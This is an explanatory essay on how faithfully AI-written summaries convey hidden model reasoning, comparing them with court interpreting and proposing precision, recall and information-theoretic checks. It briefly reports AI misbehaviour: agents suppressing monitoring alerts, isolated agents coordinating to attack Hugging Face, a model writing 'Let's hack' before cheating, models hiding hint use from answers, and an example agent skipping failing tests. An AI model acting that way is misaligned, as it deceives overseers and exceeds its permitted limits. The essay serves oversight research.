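# Checking the faithfulness of AI-written summaries and translations of other AI systems

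## Why people read AI reasoning through another AI

People who use AI systems for difficult work often rely on another AI system's account of what the first one did. The most common case is the reasoning summary. Most leading language models now write a long working text before they answer, but the companies that run them usually hide it and show at most a shortened version, which a second model may have written. People also use models to summarize the logs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) and the messages that agents send one another.

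This difficulty existed before computers. A judge who hears a witness through an interpreter, or a minister who negotiates through one, depends on a version of what somebody said and cannot follow the original. The same terms can describe human interpreting and AI summaries or translations. The source is what someone or something originally said, wrote or computed. The rendition is the summary or translation that reaches the reader, and the intermediary is the person or model that produces it. A summarizer is an intermediary model that condenses another model's reasoning, messages or logs for people.

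### Raw reasoning

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Developers train reasoning models to produce many tokens before the answer. In this text, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks it and perhaps switches to another. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it is also called raw reasoning.

On hard problems, a model's written reasoning helps it reach the answer, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers as the model computes each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. So a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which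 serves as working memory. Because models learn first from human writing, they tend to use words in this text much as people do.

Developers have mostly rewarded reasoning models for reaching the right answer and left the reasoning ungraded, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in answers. Korbak and colleagues mention traces in which a model about to cheat had written "Let's hack". Safety researchers value the reasoning for that reason, and many developers run automated monitors that read it and flag suspicious passages.

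The working-memory argument holds only as long as models need to write out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported a large increase in the tasks its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, can complete without written reasoning.

### Why providers show a summary instead

The simplest reason is length. OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and the upper end would fill several dozen printed pages. Few people read that much. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who had to find errors in reasoning traces called them overlong, repetitive and badly organized, and had trouble following them where the model corrected itself or branched. Some complained that there was no summary. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility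 of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces also hamper weaker models that oversee stronger ones. Google gave a similar reason when it replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few users of the Gemini app ever read the thoughts.

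Commercial protection is another reason. A rival can train a cheaper model on the reasoning of a better one, which is called distillation. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) lists fear of distillation as one of OpenAI's two main motives for secrecy, and OpenAI still describes some of its handling of reasoning data as a safeguard against it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, refers more broadly to "preventing misuse" and warns that several of the company's models may refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer. When Anthropic first showed Claude's reasoning to users, it warned that attackers might study it to get round the model's safeguards. Anyone checking a summary has to consider that the provider may have left things out for reasons other than the reader's convenience, since a summary complete enough to train a rival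 model on would not prevent distillation.

OpenAI's other motive, according to the Social Science Research Council, is to avoid pressure to clean up the model's reasoning. If customers saw all of it, the company would feel pressure to train the model to leave out unpleasant material, and the model might learn to hide its bad intentions instead of losing them. Because of this risk, Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend for or against showing raw reasoning to users.

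### Reasoning that people cannot follow

So far we have assumed that a patient person could read the original reasoning, but this is becoming less certain. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that training on outcomes alone gives a model no particular incentive to keep its reasoning readable. They noted that earlier, smaller models trained this way had drifted from ordinary English. The same year, Schoen and colleagues saw this drift in leading reasoning models, which used words in ways no human writer would.

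By 2026 OpenAI was supplying translations of AI reasoning. In a report about agents that had suppressed the company's monitoring alerts, it printed passages of the agents' reasoning beside what it labelled "plain-language interpretations". Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI did this because readers could not have understood the originals. Readers who doubt a summary of plain English can check it against the source if they have access, but access helps less with reasoning like this because they may also need help to understand the source.

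The evidence suggests that illegible reasoning occurs in leading models, but it does not support an estimate of how often. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation, but says it is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, but this is weak evidence about odd language. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the text, and it can fall because the model does more of its work without writing anything down. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), assigned by a language model calibrated against human ratings. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind reports something close to this, and the others define legibility in their own ways.

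### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

In early December 2026, none of the three companies offered raw reasoning as an ordinary feature of its developer interface. Their guides are undated, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's appear to be from late 2026, judging by the models they cover.

OpenAI states in a guide covering GPT-6.2 Astra that it does not expose raw reasoning. Developers receive a summary only if they request one, and may first have to verify their organization's identity. Anthropic states in a guide covering Claude Fable 5.2 that no display setting returns the raw text, and that the summary is written by a different model from the one the customer addressed. Its newer models also return no summary by default, though the customer pays for the full reasoning either way. Anthropic gives its own assurance that summarization "preserves the key ideas". Google's *Gemini thinking*, which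 covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series but not Gemini 4, describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts" that are available on request. However, Google's documentation for the app-building toolkit Firebase tells developers they can view "the full thinking process" in Google's AI Studio, which, taken literally, would mean the raw text.

The practice is recent, and developers have moved towards concealing their models' reasoning. Readers could see Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own reasoning in early 2025. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* records the switch to summaries with the Claude 4 models later that year. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, showed users all of its R1 model's reasoning. When a model's weights are public, researchers can generate and read as much of its reasoning as they like. A few outsiders also get access to raw reasoning by agreement. Davies and Bearman describe a pilot in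 which developers gave it to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Everybody else is in much the same position as in June 2025, when the Social Science Research Council observed that no tool existed to assess how faithful the summaries were.

The summaries also read as though the original model had written them. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is several first-person sentences long and includes the idea of adding "a hint of that charm" to the answer. The answer itself is one short sentence. Google's sample, for a school algebra problem, refers to the model's gut feeling. Court interpreters also speak in the first person, but everyone in the courtroom can see that the interpreter and the witness are different people.

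Reasoning summaries are only one kind of AI-written account. Some Claude models write short progress updates between steps of a long task, and Anthropic lets developers display these while keeping the reasoning hidden. Coding agents report what they changed. Monitors send the person on duty a flag and perhaps a sentence of explanation. When many agents work together, they can produce more text than any person can read. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another set up a message board and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account from Argentina's defence university, reports more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning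 and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. To read everything once between them, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day. Investigators in that position have to sample, search, or let a model condense the material.

### Four tiers between computation and reader

It helps to know how directly a text reflects the AI system it describes. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four tiers of access and complain that researchers treat them as interchangeable when drawing conclusions. The last column of the table shows the same invented example at each tier. In the example, a user asks when a bridge opened and mentions that a colleague thinks it was 1932.

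| Tier | What it contains | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations (the lists of numbers that represent the model's internal state) and the causal pathways between them | The colleague's remark tips the result towards 1932 |
| II. Raw reasoning | The tokens the model writes before its answer | "Probably 1932, possibly 1934. I can't confirm either. Go with 1932." |
| III. Processed reasoning | A summarized, filtered or compressed version of tier II | "Recalled that the bridge opened in 1932." |
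| IV. User-facing explanation | What the interface or report finally presents | "Historical records confirm that the bridge opened in 1932." |

The second tier leaves out the colleague, and the third leaves out the doubt. The fourth adds records that nobody consulted. All four are fluent, and a reader who has only the fourth cannot tell that anything was removed or added.

Li and colleagues expect this kind of damage. They argue that providers who summarize a trace may remove the hedging and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. But their experiments cover only the first two tiers, so they have not tested this claim about the step from raw reasoning to summary.

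*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It compares hidden reasoning recovered from Claude models working on competition mathematics with the summaries that customers would have seen. The reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries. In one case, the model tentatively recalled a value and the summary stated it as definite, although the model only worked it out properly two sentences later. Another summary covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and contained no mathematics. These are individual cases from one kind of task, so they don't show how often summaries go wrong elsewhere.

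A difference between tiers is not always a fault. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to keep a password secret. Its answers almost never revealed the password, but the summaries of its reasoning often did. It was correct for the answers (the fourth tier) to omit the password, even though the summaries (the third tier) included it. Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader is trying to find out. A faithful rendition is therefore one that neither omits nor adds anything that would change what the reader concludes about the source.

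### Two questions about faithfulness

The bridge example combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the summary (tier III) matches the reasoning (tier II), and the second is whether the reasoning matches the computation (tier I). Researchers use "faithful" for both, and much of the published work on faithfulness concerns the second.

Anthropic ran the best-known test of the second question in 2025. Its researchers added a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. They kept the cases in which the model used the hint and checked whether its raw reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. With a more troubling group of hints, including one that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access to a system, the figures were 41%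 and 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The researchers acknowledged that ordinary requests don't contain planted hints, and that the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing. Written reasoning should be most informative when a model does need it to reach an answer.

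Later results are more mixed. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. The low rates found in 2025 evidently do not apply to all reasoning models. The new rates are also somewhat uncertain, because in earlier work by Young, three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

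Using a keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their answers. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgment, though part of the gap may exist because answers are shorter than reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answers misses most of the acknowledgments, and someone who reads a summary of the reasoning depends on the summarizer to include them.

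Whether a summary or translation matches its source is a separate question from whether the source reflects the model's computation. An interpreter who translates a lie accurately has done the job well, but the court still hears a lie. In the same way, a perfect summary of misleading reasoning will mislead, and a careless summary can distort reasoning that reflected the computation accurately. Even full access does not guarantee a correct judgment, since a jury of models in one of Li and colleagues' tests misjudged analyses even though it had the correct answers. The discussion below mainly covers the first question, which has been studied much less, although people have centuries of practice in asking it about each other.

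### The judge and the interpreter

When a judge does not know a witness's language, the court acts on what the interpreter says, and in many courts the official transcript records only the interpreter's words. The judge can notice some problems unaided, such as a two-minute answer translated as four words, or a witness who looks baffled by a simple question. A lawyer who happens to know both languages may object. But the judge has to trust the interpreter on the content, because a fluent, confident mistranslation sounds the same as an accurate translation.

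Courts, translators and diplomats have developed five checks that make this trust less blind. They keep the original, usually as a recording, so that someone who knows the language can consult it later. For written texts, they can commission a back-translation, in which a second translator puts the translation back into the source language so that it can be compared with the original. They can appoint a check interpreter, who listens to the first interpreter and reports errors. They can certify interpreters by testing their skill before anyone relies on it. They can also keep records of known errors, which show what tends to go wrong and where.

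Each has at least a rough counterpart for AI, but a summarizer differs from an interpreter in ways that affect all five. The most obvious difference is scale. An interpreter's mistakes affect one room at a time, while a single summarizer may serve every customer of a large provider. If it tends to drop the word "probably", it does so for all of them. A summarizer also works fast. A court can stop an interpreter, ask for the answer again and wait, but Anthropic's summaries stream to the customer as they are generated.

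Summarizing changes what counts as an error. Court interpreters aim to render everything, including hesitations, so any omission is an error. A summarizer that cuts five pages to one has to drop most of the text, so an omission is an error only if including the missing part would have led the reader to a different conclusion. Two careful checkers can disagree about that.

Court interpreters swear an oath. They can lose their certification and livelihood, and they may be prosecuted if they deliberately mislead a court. None of this applies to an AI summarizer. The company that runs the summarizer has a reputation to protect, but it is usually not independent, because it also built the model being summarized. However, a summarizer can be tested in ways no interpreter would tolerate. Testers can give it the same source a thousand times, or ten thousand sources with a known fact hidden in each.

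## What counts as a distortion and how to measure it

To test an intermediary, we must first decide what counts as an error. Studies of interpreting usually begin with three kinds. An omission leaves out something the speaker said, an addition puts in something they did not say, and a substitution replaces what they said with something else. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of interpreting between Azeri and Persian in an emergency department, sorted errors this way. Its two reviewers agreed closely on omissions and additions but only fairly well on substitutions. Noticing that a phrase is missing is easier than deciding whether two phrases in different languages mean the same thing.

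An interpreter can also keep the content of what someone says but change how it is said. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a handbook for lawyers, reproduces a list of eight common interpreter errors, most of them of this kind. Interpreters switch from the first person to the third, drop hesitations and unfinished sentences, swap active and passive verbs, add or delete words like "sir", and clean up street language. These changes can alter how certain or polite a speaker sounds and who seems responsible for what happened.

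The table applies each kind of error to two invented sources. In the first, a witness says in another language, "He pushed me, and I dropped the glass." In the second, an AI agent writes in its reasoning, "I skipped the tests because they kept failing. The fix probably works."

| Change | The witness, as interpreted | The agent, as summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I dropped the glass." | "The fix probably works." |
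| Addition | "He pushed me twice, and I dropped the glass." | "I told the user that I skipped the tests because they kept failing. The fix probably works." |
| Substitution | "He pushed me, and I threw the glass." | "I skipped the tests because they were slow. The fix probably works." |
| Certainty | "I think he pushed me, and I dropped the glass." | "I skipped the tests because they kept failing. The fix works." |
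| Politeness | "He pushed me, sir, and I dropped the glass." | "Unfortunately I had to skip the tests, which kept failing. The fix probably works." |
| Agency | "He pushed me, and the glass fell." | "The tests kept failing and did not run. The fix probably works." |

A checker who looks only for missing or invented facts could pass the last three rows. Simple error counts don't help much either. In *An analysis of errors in Chinese–Spanish sight translation by Chinese university students*, where students translated written texts aloud, 81% of the errors were substitutions, 17% omissions and 2% additions. Most of the substitutions were wrong words, and a harmless one counts the same as one that reverses a sentence's meaning.

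### Small changes of manner in court

The best-known evidence on manner comes from *The Bilingual Courtroom*, by the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson. She spent seven months observing interpreted proceedings in US federal, state and municipal courts, and analysed 114 hours of recordings in Spanish and English. Interpreters made lawyers' questions harsher or gentler than the originals, and made witnesses seem more or less cooperative. They also changed who seemed to be to blame. A Spanish speaker can say *se me cayó el vaso*, roughly "the glass fell on me", where English speakers would normally say "I dropped the glass". An interpreter who chooses the natural English sentence makes the witness sound more at fault.

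The interpreters made most of these changes unconsciously. They considered vocabulary their main linguistic problem and paid little attention to tone or implied blame, so asking an intermediary whether a rendition is accurate will not reveal errors like these.

Berk-Seligson then tested whether the changes affect listeners. Mock jurors heard recordings of Spanish testimony interpreted into English. The versions differed in features such as politeness, formality, hedging (words like "sort of" or "I think") and the use of active or passive verbs. In *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (2002), Berk-Seligson reports that interpreters can change the politeness of testimony, and that this changes the mock jurors' impression of the witness.

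The Open University's free course *Exploring languages and cultures* gives results for the same four features, taken from a 1996 law article by Gibbons and Grabau. Mock jurors rated how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy witnesses seemed. Witnesses got better ratings when the interpreter added "sir" or "ma'am", and when the English was more formal than the Spanish. They generally seemed less intelligent or less trustworthy when the interpreter made active sentences passive. Hedges made them sound unsure. In each case, a juror who spoke no Spanish would have attributed the interpreter's choice of words to the witness.

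These results concern impressions, which may not change verdicts. *Well…ah…* (2000), an experiment by Mendoza and colleagues, measured verdicts. A prosecution witness testified in Spanish through an interpreter. Jurors convicted the defendant 47% of the time when the testimony contained no hedges or hesitations, and 34% of the time when it did. The effect also depended on the juror's dominant language, so the difference of 13 percentage points may not hold for other juries. Still, an interpreter who removed the hedges and hesitations would have removed a feature that influenced verdicts.

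Sandra Hale, a linguist and court interpreter, found the same habits in Australia. In *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?* (2002), she concluded that interpreters tend to keep the content of witnesses' answers but constantly alter the style, sometimes to the witness's advantage and sometimes not. Her 2004 book, *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, draws on 17 hearings in New South Wales. According to Angermeyer's *Book Review* (2005), interpreters left out the words "well", "now" and "see" from lawyers' questions "almost systematically". They also turned some of the statements that lawyers use to corner a witness ("I put it to you that...") into ordinary questions, which made cross-examination gentler. In witnesses' answers, they dropped repetitions, pauses and hedges but added their own hesitations while working out what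 to say.

Hale also ran listening experiments with bilingual people and with English-speaking law students. Both groups rated confident speech above hesitant speech. The bilingual listeners rated original testimony differently from the interpreted version, but gave the two similar ratings when the interpretation reproduced the witness's hesitations, which is evidence that the change of style caused the difference. But Angermeyer complains that the book makes many numerical claims without testing whether they are statistically significant, so the finding that interpreters change style is better supported than any particular percentage.

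These experiments suggest that a summary that drops a model's hedges would change how much readers trust the model's answer, although none of the participants were reading about an AI system.

### Precision and recall

Two simple measures, precision and recall, capture most errors of content. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's material statements that the summary preserves. To calculate them, a checker breaks the summary into separate claims, lists the material statements in the source, and matches the two lists against each other.

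Suppose a summary of an agent's reasoning contains 12 claims. The reasoning supports 10 of them, and each of those 10 matches a different one of the reasoning's 40 material statements. Precision is 10/12, or 83%, and recall is 10/40, or 25%. An addition lowers precision, an omission lowers recall, and a substitution usually lowers both because it replaces a supported claim with an unsupported one. A change of certainty may lower neither if the checker accepts "the fix works" as a match for "the fix probably works".

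Precision and recall need different standards. Low precision is a fault in a summary of any length, since even a very short one can be accurate. Precision is especially important when readers can't interpret the source themselves. For example, descriptions of a model's activations can contain false claims, and readers can't make sense of the activations to check them. Low recall may only mean that the summary is short. If each claim covers one statement, a summary of 12 claims can cover at most 12 of the source's 40 statements, or 30%, so a recall of 25% is close to the maximum.

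Someone checking a summary needs to see precision and recall separately. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The summary in the example has an F1 score of 38%, but a rambling summary with 25% precision and 83% recall would also score 38%, though three quarters of it would be unsupported. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, used an F1 score to compare the facts that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cited in 22 human-rights cases with the facts that the court cited. The model scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The researchers sensibly also measured groundedness, the share of the model's references that pointed to a real paragraph.

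Precision and recall can be badly misleading, even when used together. Suppose a summary keeps 39 of the 40 statements and adds nothing false, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 97.5%. The missing statement is "the tests were skipped", so a manager deciding whether to release the code now believes that everything is in order. A summary containing only that statement would have had a recall of 2.5% but would have been far more useful.

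One remedy is to weight the statements by importance. Let wᵢ be the importance of statement i, and let kᵢ be 1 if the summary keeps it and 0 if it doesn't. Weighted recall is then Σwᵢkᵢ/Σwᵢ. If the statement about the skipped tests has a weight of 100 and every other statement has a weight of 1, the long summary scores 39/139, or 28%, and the single sentence scores 100/139, or 72%. The single sentence now ranks higher, as it should, but this ranking depends on somebody's choice of 100 as the weight.

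Weighting each statement separately also fails to account for repetition. If the reasoning mentions the skipped tests twice, a summary can safely drop either mention but not both. Courts have reasoned similarly about interpreting errors. In a 1999 Georgia capital case cited by Norton Tooby, alleged errors did not lead to a reversal because other witnesses had given the same evidence.

### What a summary cannot add

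The raw reasoning may itself leave out things the model did. Even the most capable summarizer cannot recover them if it sees only the reasoning, and information theory gives a precise reason.

Let T be the fact about the model's conduct that the reader wants to know, such as whether it ran the tests. Let R be the raw reasoning and S the summary. All three vary from run to run, so we can treat them as random variables. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before learning Y and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

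If the summarizer sees only R, the summary can depend on T only through R. It follows that

I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R).

To see why, consider how much R and S together reveal about T. A reader could take them in either order, and the total is the same:

I(T;R) + I(T;S|R) = I(T;S) + I(T;R|S).

The term I(T;S|R) is the information about T that the summary adds for someone who has already read the reasoning. It is zero because the summarizer worked only from the reasoning. The term I(T;R|S) is the information about T that the reasoning adds for someone who has already read the summary, and it cannot be negative. So the summary contains at most as much information about T as the reasoning does, and the difference is exactly I(T;R|S).

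Suppose a model skips the tests in half of its runs, which makes H(T) one bit. Its reasoning mentions the skipping in 80% of those runs and never in the others, so it carries about 0.61 bits about T. If the summarizer keeps only half of the mentions, the summary carries about 0.24 bits.

Anything a summarizer writes that is not in the reasoning is a guess about this particular run. The guess may be good if the summarizer knows that such models often skip failing tests, but a reader with the same background knowledge could have made it too. Summaries can still be useful, because the inequality limits the information in the text, not how much of it a reader takes in. A busy person may learn far more from one accurate page than from forty pages they would not read.

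The limit rises if the summarizer sees more. Call the user's prompt P. A summarizer that sees both the prompt and the reasoning satisfies

I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R,P) = I(T;R) + I(T;P|R),

where the last term is what the prompt reveals about T beyond the reasoning. In the hint experiments, for example, a model might follow the professor's remark without ever mentioning it. A summarizer with the prompt could point out that the remark was there and that the model chose the same option. For skipped tests, a log of the commands the agent ran would be better still. Strictly, such points are additions, because the reasoning does not contain them. A checker who wants to allow them should count the prompt and the log as part of the source, and the summary should make clear which claims come from where.

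*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* shows something similar in medicine, when one intermediary works from another's output. The study tested two AI systems that write clinical notes from what they hear, using simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. One system carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's speech, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's, probably because they could also use the clinician's own words, which were in the language of the notes. Omissions carried over more often (6 and 7 of 9) than additions (1 of 4 for both systems). The numbers are small, but it makes sense that material the interpreter has left out is hard to restore.

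### Who decides what is material

Measuring recall requires someone to write a list of material statements. Courts treat everything as material, but scholars disagree about how far this extends to style. Hale wants interpreters trained to reproduce hesitations and even grammatical errors, and Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised Experts in Court*, also consider hedges and fillers central to a fair hearing. Angermeyer objects that listeners' prejudices make hesitant speakers seem less credible, and that an interpreter who carefully reproduces the hesitation helps those prejudices take effect. Angermeyer also doubts that interpreters could know enough about dialect and social class to do this well.

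That objection is somewhat weaker when the speaker is a model, because keeping the model's "probably" in a summary treats nobody unjustly. The hedge can also be wrong, since a model may sound doubtful about correct claims, but readers can only find that out if the summary keeps the hedge.

The provider currently decides what is material in an AI summary when it designs the summarizer, and it has commercial reasons to leave some things out. What is material also depends on the reader. A programmer looking for a bug needs to know which approaches the agent abandoned, an auditor needs to know whether it exceeded its permissions, and a student may only want the method, so one recall score cannot suit all of them. It would be more informative to choose a short list of questions for each kind of reader before the summary is written, such as whether the agent skipped any checks or was unsure of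 the result, and then measure how often the summary leads to the right answers.

Raina and colleagues give some reason for caution about letting another model judge what is material. They asked three law students trained in human-rights cases and three leading language models to rate GPT-5.4's legal analyses. The models' ratings were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students'. Consistency among automated judges is therefore poor evidence that they have identified what an expert reader would care about, though the study was small, with only three human raters.

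### Importance to the answer

Under a standard that might seem more objective, a reasoning step is important if it changed the answer, whatever readers think of it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured importance this way and then asked whether judges could recognize important steps from the text.

Du and colleagues stop the reasoning before a given step and let the model continue from there 50 times, recording how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same from just after the step. The difference between the two rates is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. If the model reaches the answer in 50% of continuations from before the step and 90% from after it, the step has an advantage of 0.4. They call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% confident that it shifts the probability of the original answer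 by more than 0.1 in either direction.

They applied this mainly to small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family working on mathematics problems. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, and it was hard to tell which. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake in very similar words. The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. A summarizer that kept only one of them, based on their wording, could easily keep the wrong one.

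Language models were poor at judging which steps in a solution mattered. The best one without special training scored about one-ninth of the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given random error in the measurements. Training helped, but mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the steps that trained judges ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were consequential in those solutions, compared with only 8% to 16% in correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the text of a correct solution may contain little usable information about which steps mattered. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so much larger models might do better, although size made little difference among the trained judges.

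Some kinds of step were consequential more often than others, including, in correct solutions, steps in which the model dealt with its own uncertainty. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' worry about summaries that strip out hedging, since the hedged passages may have determined the answer.

In another test, the model judged whether the narrator of an anecdote was in the wrong. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt did suggest one, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. An accurate summary of such reasoning would describe considerations that had almost no effect on the result.

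Advantage is still the wrong standard for choosing what to tell a reader. A step can be logically necessary and have no advantage, because the model would have got there from any starting point. More importantly, the decision to skip the tests may not change the agent's final code, in which case its advantage would be zero even though it was the statement the manager most needed to see.

### What models and providers leave out

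Young's earlier work found that models mention a misleading hint far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Both texts contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%.

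We can read these figures as recall and precision for a single material fact. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, and the answer also mentioned it in 3,402 of them, a recall of 37%. Of the 3,450 answers that mentioned the hint, all but 48 had reasoning that mentioned it too, a precision of nearly 99%.

How often the models mentioned a hint in their answers depended on the type of hint. When they followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both their reasoning and their answers 58.8% of the time. When they followed supposedly leaked or unauthorized information, they mentioned it only in their reasoning 62.7% of the time. This reasoning-only rate varied even more between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in an answer.

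Young detected mentions by searching for keywords. Some of these, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are common words that could appear by chance, especially in the reasoning, which is much longer than the answer. This probably exaggerates the gap. The test also compares a model's reasoning with its own answer, in which the model was not asked to list its influences, so it does not show how a separate summarizer would behave if told to report the reasoning.

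Direct evidence about providers' summaries is scarcer. Besides the lost hedge and the missing mathematics described earlier, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found a displayed summary that presented a check of a result as an independent derivation. This is a serious change because two independent derivations that agree are much stronger evidence than one derivation and a check that assumes its result.

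Sometimes there is no summary to assess. Raina and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to analyze human-rights cases using three different prompts. With minimal guidance, the provider's reasoning summary was empty in 50% of cases. It was empty in 20% with an expert's step-by-step instructions, and in 7% with a strategy that the model had drawn from the court's official guide. The model had produced reasoning, since OpenAI charged for an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 reasoning tokens per case, depending on the prompt. An empty summary has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no claims to check. Software that averages precision over many summaries may skip these cases, and the average will then overstate the quality of what readers received.

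## Keeping the original so that it can be checked

Precision and recall both compare a rendition with its source, so nobody can calculate either once the source is gone. An American drug case shows why keeping the source matters.

*No Hablo Ingles* (Shulman, 1993) describes a wiretapped phone call in which a Cuban man told someone who wanted a loan, in Spanish, that he didn't even have ten *kilos*. The court interpreter took this to mean kilograms, and the court convicted him. Among Cubans, however, *kilo* commonly means a cent. A more experienced interpreter later listened to the tape and corrected the word, which led to the reversal of the conviction.

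Shulman adds that the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed if the man had said the same thing while testifying, unless another interpreter had been in the room. When the court's record contains only the English, a lawyer on appeal who suspects a mistranslation has no way to prove it. The tape existed during the trial, but it helped only when somebody who knew the word listened to it.

### Asking the interpreter afterwards

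If no recording exists, a court can call the interpreter as a witness. American courts have disagreed for well over a century about whether the interpreter must testify, mainly in cases that began with a police interview. In these interviews, a suspect answers questions through an interpreter, and the officer later tells the court what the suspect said, but the officer knows only what the interpreter said. Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning a second-hand report of somebody's words, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who spoke them.

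Many judges have avoided the problem by treating the interpreter's words as the suspect's own. A Massachusetts court reasoned in 1892 that two people who talk through an interpreter make the interpreter their joint agent. Later courts added that the interpreter is merely a "conduit". Under an influential 1991 federal ruling, the judge considers which side supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how well qualified the interpreter was, and whether later events fitted the translation. The test is practical because a judge can answer all four questions without hearing the original, but an honest and well-qualified interpreter who mistook cents for kilograms could still pass it.

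In *Requiring the Police Interpreter's In-Court Testimony*, Tamura asked whether calling the interpreter to testify works any better. The study covers 301 US appellate cases from 1850 to August 2018, 228 of them criminal. Police had recorded the interview in only 12 of the criminal cases. The 242 people who interpreted in the criminal cases included 70 police officers, some of whom were also asking the questions, and 21 family members, eight of them children. Nine of the interpreters were accused of taking part in the same crime.

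Of the 96 interpreters who testified, 49% could recall what the defendant had said. Another 41% could say only that they had translated accurately, sometimes mentioning their experience with the language. Only 10% explained particular translation choices, evidence that helps a court judge whether the translation was right.

Better interpreters would not necessarily remember more. In a 1980 Oregon case, a highly qualified sign-language interpreter could recall nothing of a police interview except having interpreted it faithfully. The judge saw "an aura of trustworthiness" in this testimony but learned nothing from it about what the defendant had said. Interpreters' notes are little help, because they are mostly symbols and abbreviations meant to support short-term memory. Even when an interpreter does remember the statement, that memory is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who mistook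 *kilos* to mean kilograms will remember a man talking about kilograms.

Tamura concludes that such testimony does little to ensure accuracy unless police also have to record their interviews. With a recording, the interpreter can testify as an expert, going through the original and defending each choice. The study does not compare recorded with unrecorded cases, and appeals over-represent interviews that somebody complained about, so the percentages may not hold for police interviews in general. The argument for recording doesn't depend on those percentages, because questioning the interpreter can't recover words that nobody kept or remembers.

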